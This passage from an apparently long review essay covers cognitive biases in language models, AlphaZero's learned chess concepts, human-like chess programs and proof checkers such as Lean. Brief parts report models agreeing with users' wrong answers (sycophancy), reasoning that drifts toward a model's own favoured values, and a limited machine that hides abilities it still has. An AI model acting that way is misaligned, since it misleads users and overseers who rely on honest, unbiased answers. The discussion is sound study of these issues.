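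These findings don't necessarily conflict with those of Itzhak and colleagues, who asked which stage best explains why finished models differ, while Cheung and colleagues asked whether a bias was present before fine-tuning. Both of the pretrained models that Itzhak and colleagues used also scored close to zero on the three biases for which they list scores before fine-tuning, with no score above 0.09. Fine-tuning may bring biases out while pretraining affects which ones appear and in which direction. Itzhak and colleagues propose something like this when they describe a "latent" bias, though they infer it from behaviour and haven't located it inside a model.

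Neither experiment isolates the raters, since chat training also includes example answers and the company's own rules. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) suspect the raters for a different reason in *Behavioral Economics of AI*. They gave models classic questions about preferences, such as this pair:

- You have been given $1,000. Would you rather have a 50% chance of another $1,000, or $500 for certain?
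- You have been given $2,000. Would you rather have a 50% chance of losing $1,000, or lose $500 for certain?

Most people take the certain $500 in the first case and gamble in the second. Yet in both cases the gamble leaves them with either $1,000 or $2,000, and the certain option leaves them with $1,500.

On six questions about preferences, Claude 2 gave one human-like, irrational answer, the newer Claude 3 Haiku gave three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus gave four. On ten questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, the more advanced models were more accurate. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right, Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. Bini and colleagues conjecture that human feedback made the models' preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power made their beliefs more accurate. They didn't test this conjecture, and the models date from 2023 and 2024.

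### Does more reasoning reduce bias?

Many psychologists attribute human biases to fast, intuitive thinking that slower reasoning can override. If reasoning models work similarly, they should be less biased than ordinary models, and should become less biased the longer they reason. Kraishan (2026) tested both predictions in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*.

Kraishan tested seven models from four families on 30 decision vignettes from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, five for each of six biases. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without reasoning, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-V3, and the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Qwen3. GPT-5.1 had no separate non-reasoning version, so Kraishan compared its answers with reasoning switched on and off. The reasoning models ran with limits of up to 8,192 reasoning tokens, and every model answered each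 version of each vignette ten times at each setting. The experiment took 12,350 calls, including an extra condition for anchoring.

For each vignette, the bias score was

*s* = *k* × (*μ*_T − *μ*_C) / (*n* − 1)

where *μ*_T and *μ*_C are the average answers with and without the trigger, *n* is the number of options on the scale, and *k* is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the expected human direction. On an 11-point scale, if an anchor moves the average answer from 5 to 6.6, the score is 0.16. Ignoring the sign gives the size of the bias.

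In all four model families, the reasoning model was at least as biased as the version without reasoning. The average size of the bias was 0.031 higher with reasoning, but this difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .157). GPT-5.1 had the largest difference, with a bias of 0.299 with reasoning and 0.243 without.

Longer reasoning didn't reliably help either, but this was a weaker test because the limits had little effect on most of the models. GPT-5.1 used about 117 reasoning tokens at every setting above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit and averaged well over 1,000 tokens whatever limit Kraishan set. Only Claude's reasoning clearly grew with the limit, from none to an average of 620 tokens, and its bias stayed about the same size. Because 620 tokens is short by the standards of current models, much longer reasoning might still help.

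### Six biases, one of them human

Only one of the six biases ran in the human direction.

| Bias | What people tend to do | Mean score | Corrected *p* | Direction in the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Stay near an irrelevant number | +0.163 | .037 | Human in all seven |
| Framing | Choose differently when gains become losses | −0.336 | .010 | Opposite in all seven |
| Loss aversion | Weigh losses more than equal gains | −0.586 | .256 | Opposite in all seven |
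| Confirmation bias | Favour evidence for what they already think | −0.139 | .227 | Opposite in all seven |
| Escalation of commitment | Continue a failing plan they have invested in | −0.070 | .197 | Opposite in all seven |
| Availability | Overestimate what comes easily to mind | −0.035 | .256 | Opposite in six |

The statistics support only the first two rows. Loss aversion has the largest average, but its five vignettes gave very different results. Kraishan treats availability as absent and the other three negative results as only suggestive.

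Chance in the choice of vignettes could make all seven models lean the same way, though Kraishan argues it wouldn't. The models all saw the same vignettes, so an oddity in one vignette might push every model in the same direction. No people took the test, so the "human direction" is the benchmark's prediction, which people might not have followed on these items.

In principle, the two versions of a loss aversion vignette differ only in something irrelevant, so a rational chooser should score 0. But Kraishan also notes that someone who simply maximised the expected amount of money would produce the reversal on these items. If so, the negative score may reflect good judgement by that norm rather than a bias in the other direction.

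This is one researcher's experiment on a small set of vignettes, and none of the models was at the frontier in 2026. Its results also conflict with earlier work, including Malberg and colleagues' own tests, which found biases in the human direction. Kraishan used newer models, averaged ten answers instead of scoring single ones, and sampled only a few of the benchmark's items. Kraishan can't tell which of these explains the different results.

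"Framing" also covers several different effects. Kraishan's vignettes concern gains and losses. *FramingQA* (2026) tests questions that contain a false assumption and reports that models are highly susceptible to them. A model could resist one kind of framing and still be misled by the other.

Anchoring is the most robust of the six, although other studies disagree about whether reasoning reduces it. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites one experiment in which reasoning models were less anchored in price negotiations, and another in which stronger GPT models remained anchored despite step-by-step reasoning. In Kraishan's experiment, more reasoning did not reduce anchoring. It should have if models anchored because they stopped adjusting too early, as people may do. The result fits better with the competing explanation that the anchor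 affects what comes to mind.

### Familiar puzzles in disguise

The idea that human-like biases emerged in language models and then disappeared goes back to Hagendorff and colleagues (2023). *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) partly supports it, reporting that much newer commercial models no longer make the classic errors on well-known psychological tests. But Avena and colleagues suspect that the models recognise the tests.

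Avena and colleagues gave eight models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, 50 textbook probability problems and 20 counterintuitive ones. Average accuracy was 96% on the textbook problems and 59% on the counterintuitive ones. The best model, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, got 84% of the counterintuitive problems right. On famous paradoxes the models were nearly perfect, with one exception, but their performance dropped by more than 20% on average when the researchers disguised the same problems.

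One problem had a different answer from the original as well as a different story. In the original Monty Hall puzzle, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. You choose a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. You should switch, because the car is behind the remaining door with probability 2/3.

In the new version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a "golden" sheep. You want the golden sheep. The host can't tell the sheep apart. He opens a door you didn't choose that has a sheep behind it, and you see that it is the ordinary one.

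- If you chose the golden sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one.
- If you chose the car, he had a 1/2 chance of revealing the ordinary one.
- If you chose the ordinary sheep, he could not have revealed it.

The first case is therefore twice as likely as the second, and you should stay. Several models gave switching as the answer. Most people new to the Monty Hall problem make a different mistake and think switching makes no difference. The models seem to have learned the answer to the famous puzzle and applied it where it didn't belong. Someone who had memorised the puzzle without understanding it might do the same.

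Step-by-step reasoning helped most models on the counterintuitive problems, unlike in Kraishan's experiment. The two results are compatible because a model can calculate and check the answer to a probability problem, just as it can check the form of a syllogism. It often can't calculate how much of a budget to allocate, so it can reason for a long time without finding a reason to ignore the anchor.

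Reasoning did not clearly protect models against bad advice, however. When Avena and colleagues added a wrong answer to each problem and presented it as the user's opinion, performance fell by 11%. It fell by 34% when they supported the wrong answer with an argument taken from another model's mistake. Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy, and some have blamed it on training models to win human approval. It is perhaps the clearest candidate for a bias that comes from raters.

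### When longer reasoning only looks helpful

*Value Leakage* (2026) covers more recent models and studies estimates in which one side of a threshold fits the model's own values better than the other. In Claude Opus 4.7, longer reasoning was associated with less bias on eight of nine questions. Researchers could easily misread this as evidence that thinking for longer made the model more objective.

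But the first estimate may explain both the length of the reasoning and the bias. Most models reasoned for longer when their first estimate was on the disfavoured side. Claude Opus 4.8's final answer was on the favoured side in 92% of cases when its first estimate was also on that side, and in 48% of cases when its first estimate was on the other side.

If the first estimates were evenly split, the final answers would be on the favoured side in 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 70% of cases. Unless the truth usually lay on that side, the reasoning would have created a bias that the first estimates didn't have. People do something similar when they check a restaurant bill only if the total seems too high. So at least one newer model shows a recognisably human pattern, whatever its source.

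### Reducing the biases

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five vignettes, but the average drop was only 0.015 from about 0.16, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = .057). Bini and colleagues asked models to think of themselves as rational investors who maximise expected utility. This made their answers somewhat more rational, but adding further useful information to the instruction didn't help.

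Warning a model against a bias can also backfire. Huang and colleagues compared prompts that discouraged a mental shortcut with prompts that drew attention to it. Discouraging the tendency to pick the first option raised their measure of independence from order by 40.5 points. But for biases of judgement, such as anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy, accuracy was 4.4 points lower with the discouraging prompt than with the prompt that drew attention to the shortcut. The latter prompt may have made the first-option bias worse, so 40.5 points may overstate the gain over an ordinary prompt.

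The difference makes some sense, because ignoring the order of the options is a clear rule that a model can follow. Being aware that an anchor may have distorted an estimate isn't enough to correct it, since the correction also depends on how large the distortion was, or what the estimate would have been without the anchor.

Huang and colleagues also changed the models' internal activity directly, using the kind of steering applied to belief bias, and reduced the share of biased answers by between 26% and 32%. In Llama 3.3 70B, this hardly affected performance on 25 tests of other abilities. In Qwen2.5-72B, steering against biases of judgement lowered performance by up to 19 points. The Llama result suggests that steering can remove much of a bias without reducing general ability. The loss in Qwen could mean that the bias and useful abilities depend on some of the same internal processes,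 or just that the method was too crude for that model.

### Do the biases come as a package?

If human concepts always brought human biases with them, a model with fairly human concepts should have most of those biases, and in the human direction. Anchoring fits this prediction, but framing did not in Kraishan's experiment. Cheung and colleagues also found a bias towards "no" in chatbots that people barely have. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an earlier study by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, which also found that models' errors on such tasks were inconsistent and mostly unlike human biases.

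This is evidence against such minds having a package of specifically human biases, but not against their having biases of some kind. A model whose answers shift in the opposite direction from people's when the framing changes is still reacting to something it should ignore, which is a limit, though a different one from the human limit.

A defender of the view that human concepts bring human limits with them could reply that the models did acquire human biases along with the concepts, and that later training suppressed or reversed those biases. Kraishan considers a similar possibility, that companies may have trained their models past neutrality. But if training can reverse a bias without changing the concepts, engineers can separate the two, which the defender denies. The defender would have to show that the training also made the concepts less human.

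The better reply is that the models' concepts aren't human enough to test whether human concepts come with human limits. Language models match people only partly on odd-one-out choices, and less well on typicality. On this view, Kraishan's models lack some human biases because they lack some of the conceptual structure that produces them. But then their anchoring isn't evidence that human concepts come with human limits either.

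The reply also implies that if the tie is a matter of degree, a model's biases should become more human as its concepts do. In the models that Bini and colleagues tested, irrational preferences became more human with size and sophistication while errors of belief became rarer, so at most one of those trends can fit this prediction. A proper test would measure both concepts and biases in the same series of models, before and after chat training, which none of these experiments did.

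## Human concepts and human errors in chess programs

Chess is a small enough world for researchers to measure concepts and errors in the same system. Players have names for the things that matter in a position, such as king safety and mobility, and programs can score them. Websites store millions of games, including the blunders and the time spent on each move. Skill has a number too. In the Elo rating system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score on average

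1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a lead of 200 points, this comes to 0.76.

### Hofstadter's bored chess program

In 1979, Hofstadter predicted that no program that could only play chess would beat everyone at it. He thought a program that strong would be generally intelligent and as temperamental as a person, and might refuse a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Davis recalls finding this far-fetched at the time, though he admits that hindsight may have affected his memory. As in the argument about adding, Hofstadter assumed that the ability requires a whole mind, and that a whole mind comes with human weaknesses.

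IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 without anything like a whole mind. For each legal move, it considered the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on for six or more steps, then scored the resulting positions. The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013), which reposts a profile of Hofstadter, puts Deep Blue's speed at up to 330 million positions a second. Kasparov could evaluate only a few dozen before he had to decide.

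Hofstadter had changed his mind a year earlier, when Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov but lost the match. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. He said Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but a machine could play chess without deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping wings. In the later profile, he responds to Deep Blue's excellent chess with "so what?", because the victory gave no insight into what thinking is.

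Deep Blue disproved the prediction, but it is weak evidence on whether human concepts bring human limits. Its programmers had written chess ideas such as king safety into the scoring function by hand, and the machine only added up the points, as a pocket calculator would.

### Looking for king safety in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero is a better test because it started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself, so it couldn't have copied concepts from people. Its neural network takes a position, assigns a probability to each possible move, and estimates how the game will end. A search procedure then uses the network to explore promising lines. With this search, AlphaZero plays better than any human. It examines far fewer positions than engines like Deep Blue, but still many more than a person would.

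McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether the network had developed human chess concepts anyway. They defined a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. Some were simple, such as whether a player has both bishops. For more complex ones, such as king safety, they used parts of the scoring function in Stockfish 8, a conventional engine.

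They then showed the network positions from 100,000 human games and recorded its internal activity, which consists of 16,384 numbers at each of 20 layers. For each concept and layer, they fitted a probe, a simple formula that predicts the concept's value *c* from a weighted sum of those numbers. A penalty kept most of the weights at zero, so that the probe had to find the concept in the network and couldn't work it out for itself. On positions the probe had not seen, its score was

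*r*² = 1 − Σ(*c* − *ĉ*)² / Σ(*c* − *c̄*)²

where *ĉ* is the prediction and *c̄* is the average value of the concept. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect prediction scores 1. As controls, the researchers fitted probes to the raw board and to random numbers.

Probes found many of the concepts in the network. From 64,000 training steps onwards, probes partway through the network predicted Stockfish's overall score with an *r*² above 0.75, so their squared errors were less than a quarter of what guessing the average would give. Probes could also tell whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network looks at least a little way ahead before any search begins.

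A few concepts never became readable, and many of these involved pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. This could be because AlphaZero doesn't use them, or it could be a side effect of the penalty, since information about pawns is spread over more of the board.

### How the concepts developed

McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's estimate of the result from six of Stockfish's broader concepts. Material, meaning which pieces each side has left, began to help predict the estimate after about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility began to help from about 32,000. Human beginners also learn the value of the pieces first, and AlphaZero's piece values settled close to the ones in beginners' books.

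Before he saw any of these measurements, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who co-wrote the paper, compared versions of AlphaZero from different points in training. He thought the main difference between the versions at 32,000 and 64,000 steps was king safety. The earlier version overestimated its own attacks and underestimated its opponent's. In games that started from sharp, tactical openings, the later version won 82.3% and drew 13.6%. That is an average score of 0.891, or a lead of about 365 Elo points.

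AlphaZero's openings developed differently from those of human players. In recorded games from 1400 to 1800, nearly everyone opened by advancing the king's pawn two squares, so the variety of first moves was equivalent to a choice among only 1.3 equally likely ones. By the end of the twentieth century, this figure had risen to about 3.7 in top-level play. AlphaZero started with all 20 legal moves equally likely and narrowed them down to the equivalent of about seven or eight. In two of four training runs, it also took up the Berlin defence, which human experts had long considered slightly inferior, soon after it learned the basics. In the other two, it settled on the traditional reply, which is about equally good.

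The rules of chess seem to lead people and machines to some of the same concepts in different ways. Both lose games when their king is exposed, but when two moves are equally good, the rules don't determine which one a player will come to favour.

### Is a readable number a concept?

A number that a probe can read out of a network may not be a concept in the fuller sense used so far, which includes links to other concepts. When a probe appears to find king safety, for example, the network might represent only something that usually accompanies it, such as the number of enemy pieces near the king. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish these cases with their method.

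The natural remedy, changing only the king's safety and seeing how the network responds, is rarely possible in chess. For example, if a queen is blocking an attack on its king, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check.

McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was most wrong. In all 12 where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish's scoring function can ignore a half-finished exchange because its search will play out the rest, but AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so its network has to take the capture into account. AlphaZero therefore seems to evaluate positions in a way that overlaps with Stockfish's but suits its own search.

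Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, set a stricter standard. For them, a concept is a unit of knowledge that one player can teach to another. Instead of starting from human ideas, they looked for new ones inside AlphaZero. They compared the line of play that its search preferred with weaker lines it had considered, and looked for a vector *v* with as few active entries as possible such that

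*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

where *z*⁺ is the network's activity along the better line and *z*⁻ its activity along a worse one. Such a vector picks out something that the good continuation has more of. They kept it only if training a weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions taught that version to choose similar moves, and if it captured something that human games don't already contain.

Strengthening one of these vectors inside AlphaZero improved its play on puzzles that required the corresponding concept. This is evidence that the network uses the vector. The probes for king safety could not provide this kind of evidence.

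The researchers then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters. Each grandmaster solved some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles, although the paper describes a case in which the lesson failed. With only four players, it is hard to know how much of the gain came from the concepts rather than from getting used to strange positions. But if even part of it did, people can learn ideas from a machine that trained without human games.

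By the fuller definition, AlphaZero has part of the human concept of king safety. It groups positions by something close to king safety, weighs this against material and mobility, and applies it to new positions. But its concept is limited to chess, while a human player can also connect an exposed king with a besieged castle, or with a company that has spent its reserves on an advertising campaign. Hofstadter expected such associations to slow a mind down. AlphaZero doesn't have them, so its speed and accuracy aren't evidence that they are harmless.

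### Programs that play like people

Other researchers have trained programs to make human mistakes. The usual way to weaken an engine is to limit its search or make it play a bad move now and then, but the weakened engine often feels wrong to play against. It may defend perfectly for 20 moves and then give away a rook.

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues described Maia, a set of networks much like AlphaZero's. They trained each network to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess at one of nine rating levels, from 1100 to 1900. Maia uses no search. At its best, it chose the human player's move slightly more than half the time, and each network was most accurate for players near its own level. Conventional engines matched human moves less often, however much the researchers weakened them. A later version, Maia-2, covers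 all levels with one network that takes the players' ratings as input.

Allie, which Yiming Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2025), also learned from human games. It matches about 56% of human moves, and it predicts how long a player will think and when they will resign. It searches longer in positions where a person would think longer. In online games against people rated from 1000 to 2600, its playing strength differed from its opponents' by an average of 49 Elo points. By the formula above, a gap of that size gives the stronger side an expected score of 0.57, compared with 0.50 for equal players.

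Matching half the moves is well above chance, since a position typically has about 25 legal moves and random guessing would match about 4%. No program could match every move, because people with the same rating often play different moves in the same position.

A made-up example shows why a strong engine does worse at this. Suppose 100 players rated 1100 reach the same position. Forty-five make a tempting capture that loses a piece, 30 find the best move, and 25 play various other moves. An engine that always finds the best move matches 30 players, while a program that has learned to predict the capture matches 45. The capture is a bias that many players share, and the scattered moves are closer to random error.

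A program that always plays the most popular move makes the errors that players share but avoids most of their random ones, as if a crowd of players voted on each move. It should therefore play better than the people it learned from, and the version of Maia trained on players rated 1100 has held a Lichess rating several hundred points higher. To play at the level of a typical individual, the program also has to reproduce the random errors, for example by choosing each move as often as people do.

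The move-matching results show that researchers can model human errors separately from playing strength. AlphaZero and Maia have similar networks, but AlphaZero learned to win and Maia learned to predict people's moves, so the network's design doesn't explain why only Maia plays like a club player.

The results don't show that Maia makes mistakes for the same reasons people do. A person may make a capture that loses a piece because they forgot about a bishop in the far corner, while Maia may have learned only that people tend to make that capture in such positions. Allie's thinking times are also closer to Turing's 30-second pause than to human slowness, because the program could move sooner but has learned how long people take.

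### Beyond the chessboard

In chess, it is fairly easy to find both halves of a double dissociation between human concepts and human errors. AlphaZero has many human chess concepts without human slowness or blunders. Conversely, an engine that counts the pieces and looks one move ahead will blunder like a beginner without having any concept of king safety. Maia, a network that predicts human moves, is a less clear case because it may well represent human concepts too. Fitting the same probes to Maia and AlphaZero would be useful. If the two networks represented king safety equally well, Maia's mistakes would have to come from how it uses the concept.

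This result is harder to extend to concepts in general, partly because of how AlphaZero learned. Every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so AlphaZero could play millions of games and get the correct outcome of each without human judgment. But only human reactions can settle whether someone would mind being compared to a winter's day, so a machine has to learn the answer from people, and it may also pick up their mistakes.

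Many concepts outside chess are also less tied to success at a single task. King safety helps any chess player win, which is probably why AlphaZero developed a similar concept. But a machine that practised alone would have no reason to develop a concept such as the Dickensian Christmas, however long it practised.

AlphaZero's strength also depends on search. During training, it ran 800 simulated lines of play before each move, so we can't credit its lack of human blunders to its concepts alone. This doesn't weaken the case that human concepts can exist without human limits, since the search didn't make the concepts any less human. But it suggests that a machine with similar concepts might need a way to check its initial evaluations to be as reliable.

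### Adding limits on purpose

If engineers can separate human errors from human concepts, they can also choose to put the errors back. Allie is useful as a practice partner because most people don't enjoy losing every game to a machine whose moves they can't follow.

Michaël Trazzi and Roman Yampolskiy proposed limiting AI to make it safer in *Building Safer AGI by Introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Trazzi and Yampolskiy suggest that an AGI would be safer if its designers restricted its computing power and memory, or made it "artificially stupid" at certain tasks by deliberately limiting it to match human ability. They survey human intellectual limits to decide which ones to build in.

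The proposal is more convincing for some limits than for others. A machine with too little memory to hold a complicated plan can't carry it out unless it gets more memory. A machine that only gives slow or wrong answers, as Allie waits before moving, still has the ability it hides. That is enough for a game, but for safety we would need to know that the machine can't start answering at its full ability. Some human limits would also make a machine more dangerous. For example, a machine that runs a hospital pharmacy could harm patients if it forgot their allergies as often as a tired nurse does.

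Predictability is a better reason for making machines resemble us, though it doesn't always require human limits. Suppose a self-driving car pulls into a gap that no human driver would attempt. Its calculations may be right, but the driver behind might brake hard and cause an accident. The car could avoid this by leaving as much space as other drivers expect. It doesn't need slow reactions to do that, and fast ones are safer if a child runs into the road.

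### Should machines think like us at all?

Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, argue that copying human intelligence is the wrong goal because there are already plenty of humans, and a machine with a human-like psychology might be able to suffer and fear death. They say that building one out of curiosity would be as irresponsible as having a child out of boredom, and that building one as a worker would be creating a slave.

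They also doubt that "human intelligence" describes one thing that engineers could copy. People vary widely in memory, imagination and empathy, and someone brilliant in one domain may be poor in another. An artificial mind with the best of every human ability would not resemble any actual person.

Dietrich and colleagues propose instead to build machines that make up for human weaknesses. An autopilot, for example, is valuable because it doesn't get distracted as easily as people do. People are also prone to cognitive biases and resist evidence against their beliefs. Dietrich and colleagues think AI can help with these problems only to the extent that it is unlike us.

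The moral part of this argument applies to some human-like traits more than others. Dietrich and colleagues worry about stress, fear and suffering, and a machine might share our concept of king safety without having any of these. They hold that human intelligence can't be separated from the rest of human psychology, but AlphaZero is at least a little evidence that some human concepts can be.

*When Planes Fly Better than Birds* (2025) takes a middle position, using the comparison Hofstadter had used for chess. Aeroplanes outperform birds without flapping, so AI may not need to reproduce human thinking either. The paper favours human-like understanding where it helps people interpret or work with a machine, and other designs where they perform better. It also asks how we could ensure that machines which don't think like us are predictable and share our moral frameworks.

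The comparison with flight supports a mixed answer in another way. Birds and planes look different, but both have wings that get lift from moving air, because the same physics applies. King safety may be like lift, something any good player needs, while forgetting about the bishop in the corner is more like flapping, which planes fly without.

Dietrich and colleagues do want machines to be like us in one respect: they should be good team players. Such a machine would recognise when a problem is too hard for it, ask for help and explain what it is doing. It would also need a theory of mind, meaning an understanding of what others know, want and find difficult, including human cognitive weaknesses.

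A machine that uses Maia might have part of that understanding without sharing the weaknesses. A coaching program could use a strong engine to find the best move and Maia to predict the mistake that a student rated 1100 is likely to make. It could then warn the student about a tempting capture before they lose a piece, while still relying on the strong engine to choose its own moves.

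## Joining a fallible thinker to reliable tools

A common remedy for human-like weaknesses is to give the fallible part a reliable tool, as a coaching program does when it combines Maia with a strong engine. Hofstadter considered this remedy in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, straight after predicting that a thinking machine would be slow at adding. He wrote that we could give the machine a pocket calculator, or build one in, and it would then answer very fast. But it would consist of "a reliable but mindless part and an intelligent but fallible part", and we could not rely on the combination any more than on a person with a calculator. He concluded that anyone who wants right answers should use the calculator alone.

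His claim is that such a combination isn't necessarily reliable, which is true. How reliable it can be depends on what the tool does.

### Errors in using a calculator

A calculator computes whatever is typed into it. Suppose someone buys three boxes of six eggs and breaks two on the way home. If they type 3 × 6 × 2, the calculator correctly displays 36, but they have 16 eggs left.

In a long task, mistakes like this accumulate. If the thinker turns each step into the right calculation with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and nothing catches its mistakes, then all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. For 50 steps at 98% accuracy, that is

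0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

So the thinker gets the task right only about 36% of the time, even though the calculator never makes a mistake. To get it right 90% of the time, the thinker would need to be about 99.8% accurate at each step. Hofstadter's objection holds here, since a better calculator wouldn't help.

With a calculator, GPT-J, the model that got a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, solved far more arithmetic problems but still failed most of them. In *Toolformer* (2023), Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues trained the model to insert calls to a calculator and other tools wherever the results helped it predict the text that followed. On SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic problems told as stories, it solved 6.3% with the tools switched off and 29.4% with them on. The much larger GPT-3 solved 10.0%. The model used the calculator for about 98% of the problems on tests of this kind, so few of its errors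 came from not using it. Presumably it often chose the wrong calculation.

Models can also use tools too much. *SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) found that language models often called tools for questions they could have answered from their own knowledge. Training them to judge when they needed help cut tool use by 24% and improved their results. Both experiments used models that are now old. Companies usually report their newest models' scores with and without tools, but those scores don't show how well a model decides when to use a tool.

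### What a checker adds

The thinker in Hofstadter's example consults its tool. But a tool can also inspect the thinker's answers and reject the wrong ones. Suppose a proposed answer is right with probability *p*, and a checker passes every right answer and a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

If 20% of the thinker's proposed answers are right, and the checker passes all of the right answers and 1% of the wrong ones, then the share of accepted answers that are right is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.008), or about 96%. This improvement takes time, because the thinker needs about five attempts on average to get an answer accepted.

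| Proposed answers that are right | Checker passes 10% of wrong answers | Passes 1% | Passes one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71% | 96% | 99.9996% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 99.99% |

A checker that passes 1% of wrong answers is good enough for a thinker that is often right, but not for one that rarely is. Letting the thinker keep trying is also risky. If it makes 100 independent attempts at a problem that has no solution, this checker has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of passing at least one.

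Checking can also make long tasks more reliable. If the same checker inspects each of the 50 steps, and the thinker redoes any step that fails, accuracy per step rises from 98% to about 99.98%. The whole task then succeeds 99% of the time instead of 36%.

In early 2026, a realistic success rate for AI on research mathematics was 20%. Eleven mathematicians set a challenge called First Proof, with 10 problems whose solutions had never appeared online. In their own trials, AI systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently offered proofs of all 10, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI then tried an unreleased model and at one point believed that at least six of its solutions were probably correct. Other mathematicians soon found possible gaps in one of the six. OpenAI's *Our First Proof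 submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

### From an informal problem to a checked proof

Experts are slow and sometimes miss errors. A proof checker is much closer to the ideal. Lean, a widely used one, is a programming language for writing proofs in which each step must follow by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks the steps, so a false theorem could get through only if the kernel had a bug or someone added a false assumption.

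Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines a language model with Lean. A "formalizer network" first turns problems written in ordinary mathematical language into Lean statements, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. This gave AlphaProof about 80 million problems to practise on, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). A mistranslation does little harm at this stage, because the resulting problem is usually still worth practising on.

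A separate "solver network" looks for proofs. It is a language model trained further on mathematics, Lean and code. At each step it receives the facts proved so far and the current goal, and it proposes a tactic, a command that either proves the goal or replaces it with simpler ones.

Suppose the goal is to show that the square of an even number is even. One tactic writes the even number as 2*k*, which leaves the goal of finding a whole number *m* such that (2*k*)² = 2*m*. Another tactic supplies a value for *m*. If the network suggests *k*², Lean won't accept the algebra, because (2*k*)² is 4*k*². If it suggests 2*k*², the two sides match and the proof is complete.

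AlphaProof searches through sequences of tactics much as AlphaZero searches through chess moves. The network gets a reward of 1 for a proof that Lean accepts and 0 otherwise, and training makes it more likely to choose tactics that lead to accepted proofs. For a very hard problem, AlphaProof also generates many variants and trains on them before it finds a proof of the original.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. DeepMind said that people had translated the problems into Lean by hand and that some solutions took up to three days. Contestants get nine hours for the whole paper. The solver network may have failed on nearly all of its attempts, but this did not make the finished proofs less reliable, because Lean checked them. A system that joins a fallible part to a reliable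 but mindless one can therefore be very reliable, as long as the mindless part checks every result before it is accepted.

Verification by Lean rules out false steps in a proof, but it can't rule out a mistake in translating the statement into Lean beforehand. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* goes too far in claiming that this verification completely eliminates hallucinations.

Models have also become more reliable without a checker. A year after AlphaProof, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad in ordinary language, without code or other tools, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. Three former medallists graded the proofs, doing the checking that Lean does for AlphaProof.

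### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

Anyone who relies on a proof checker still has to check that the statement proved is the one they meant. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Someone who forgets this can write a different statement from the one they intended and prove it correctly. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any claim follows from them. Lean will accept a proof of any claim about even prime numbers greater than 10, because there are none.

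Some checks on a formal proof are easy to automate. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and a program can search for the word. When OpenAI published ten results in August 2026, each with a Lean proof, it reported in its repository that the proofs contained no uses of "sorry", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). It is harder for a program to check whether a statement matches what its author meant. The Lean project's own leaderboard for AI systems reflects this difference. Its organisers review every new problem before they add it, but let a program verify the solutions.

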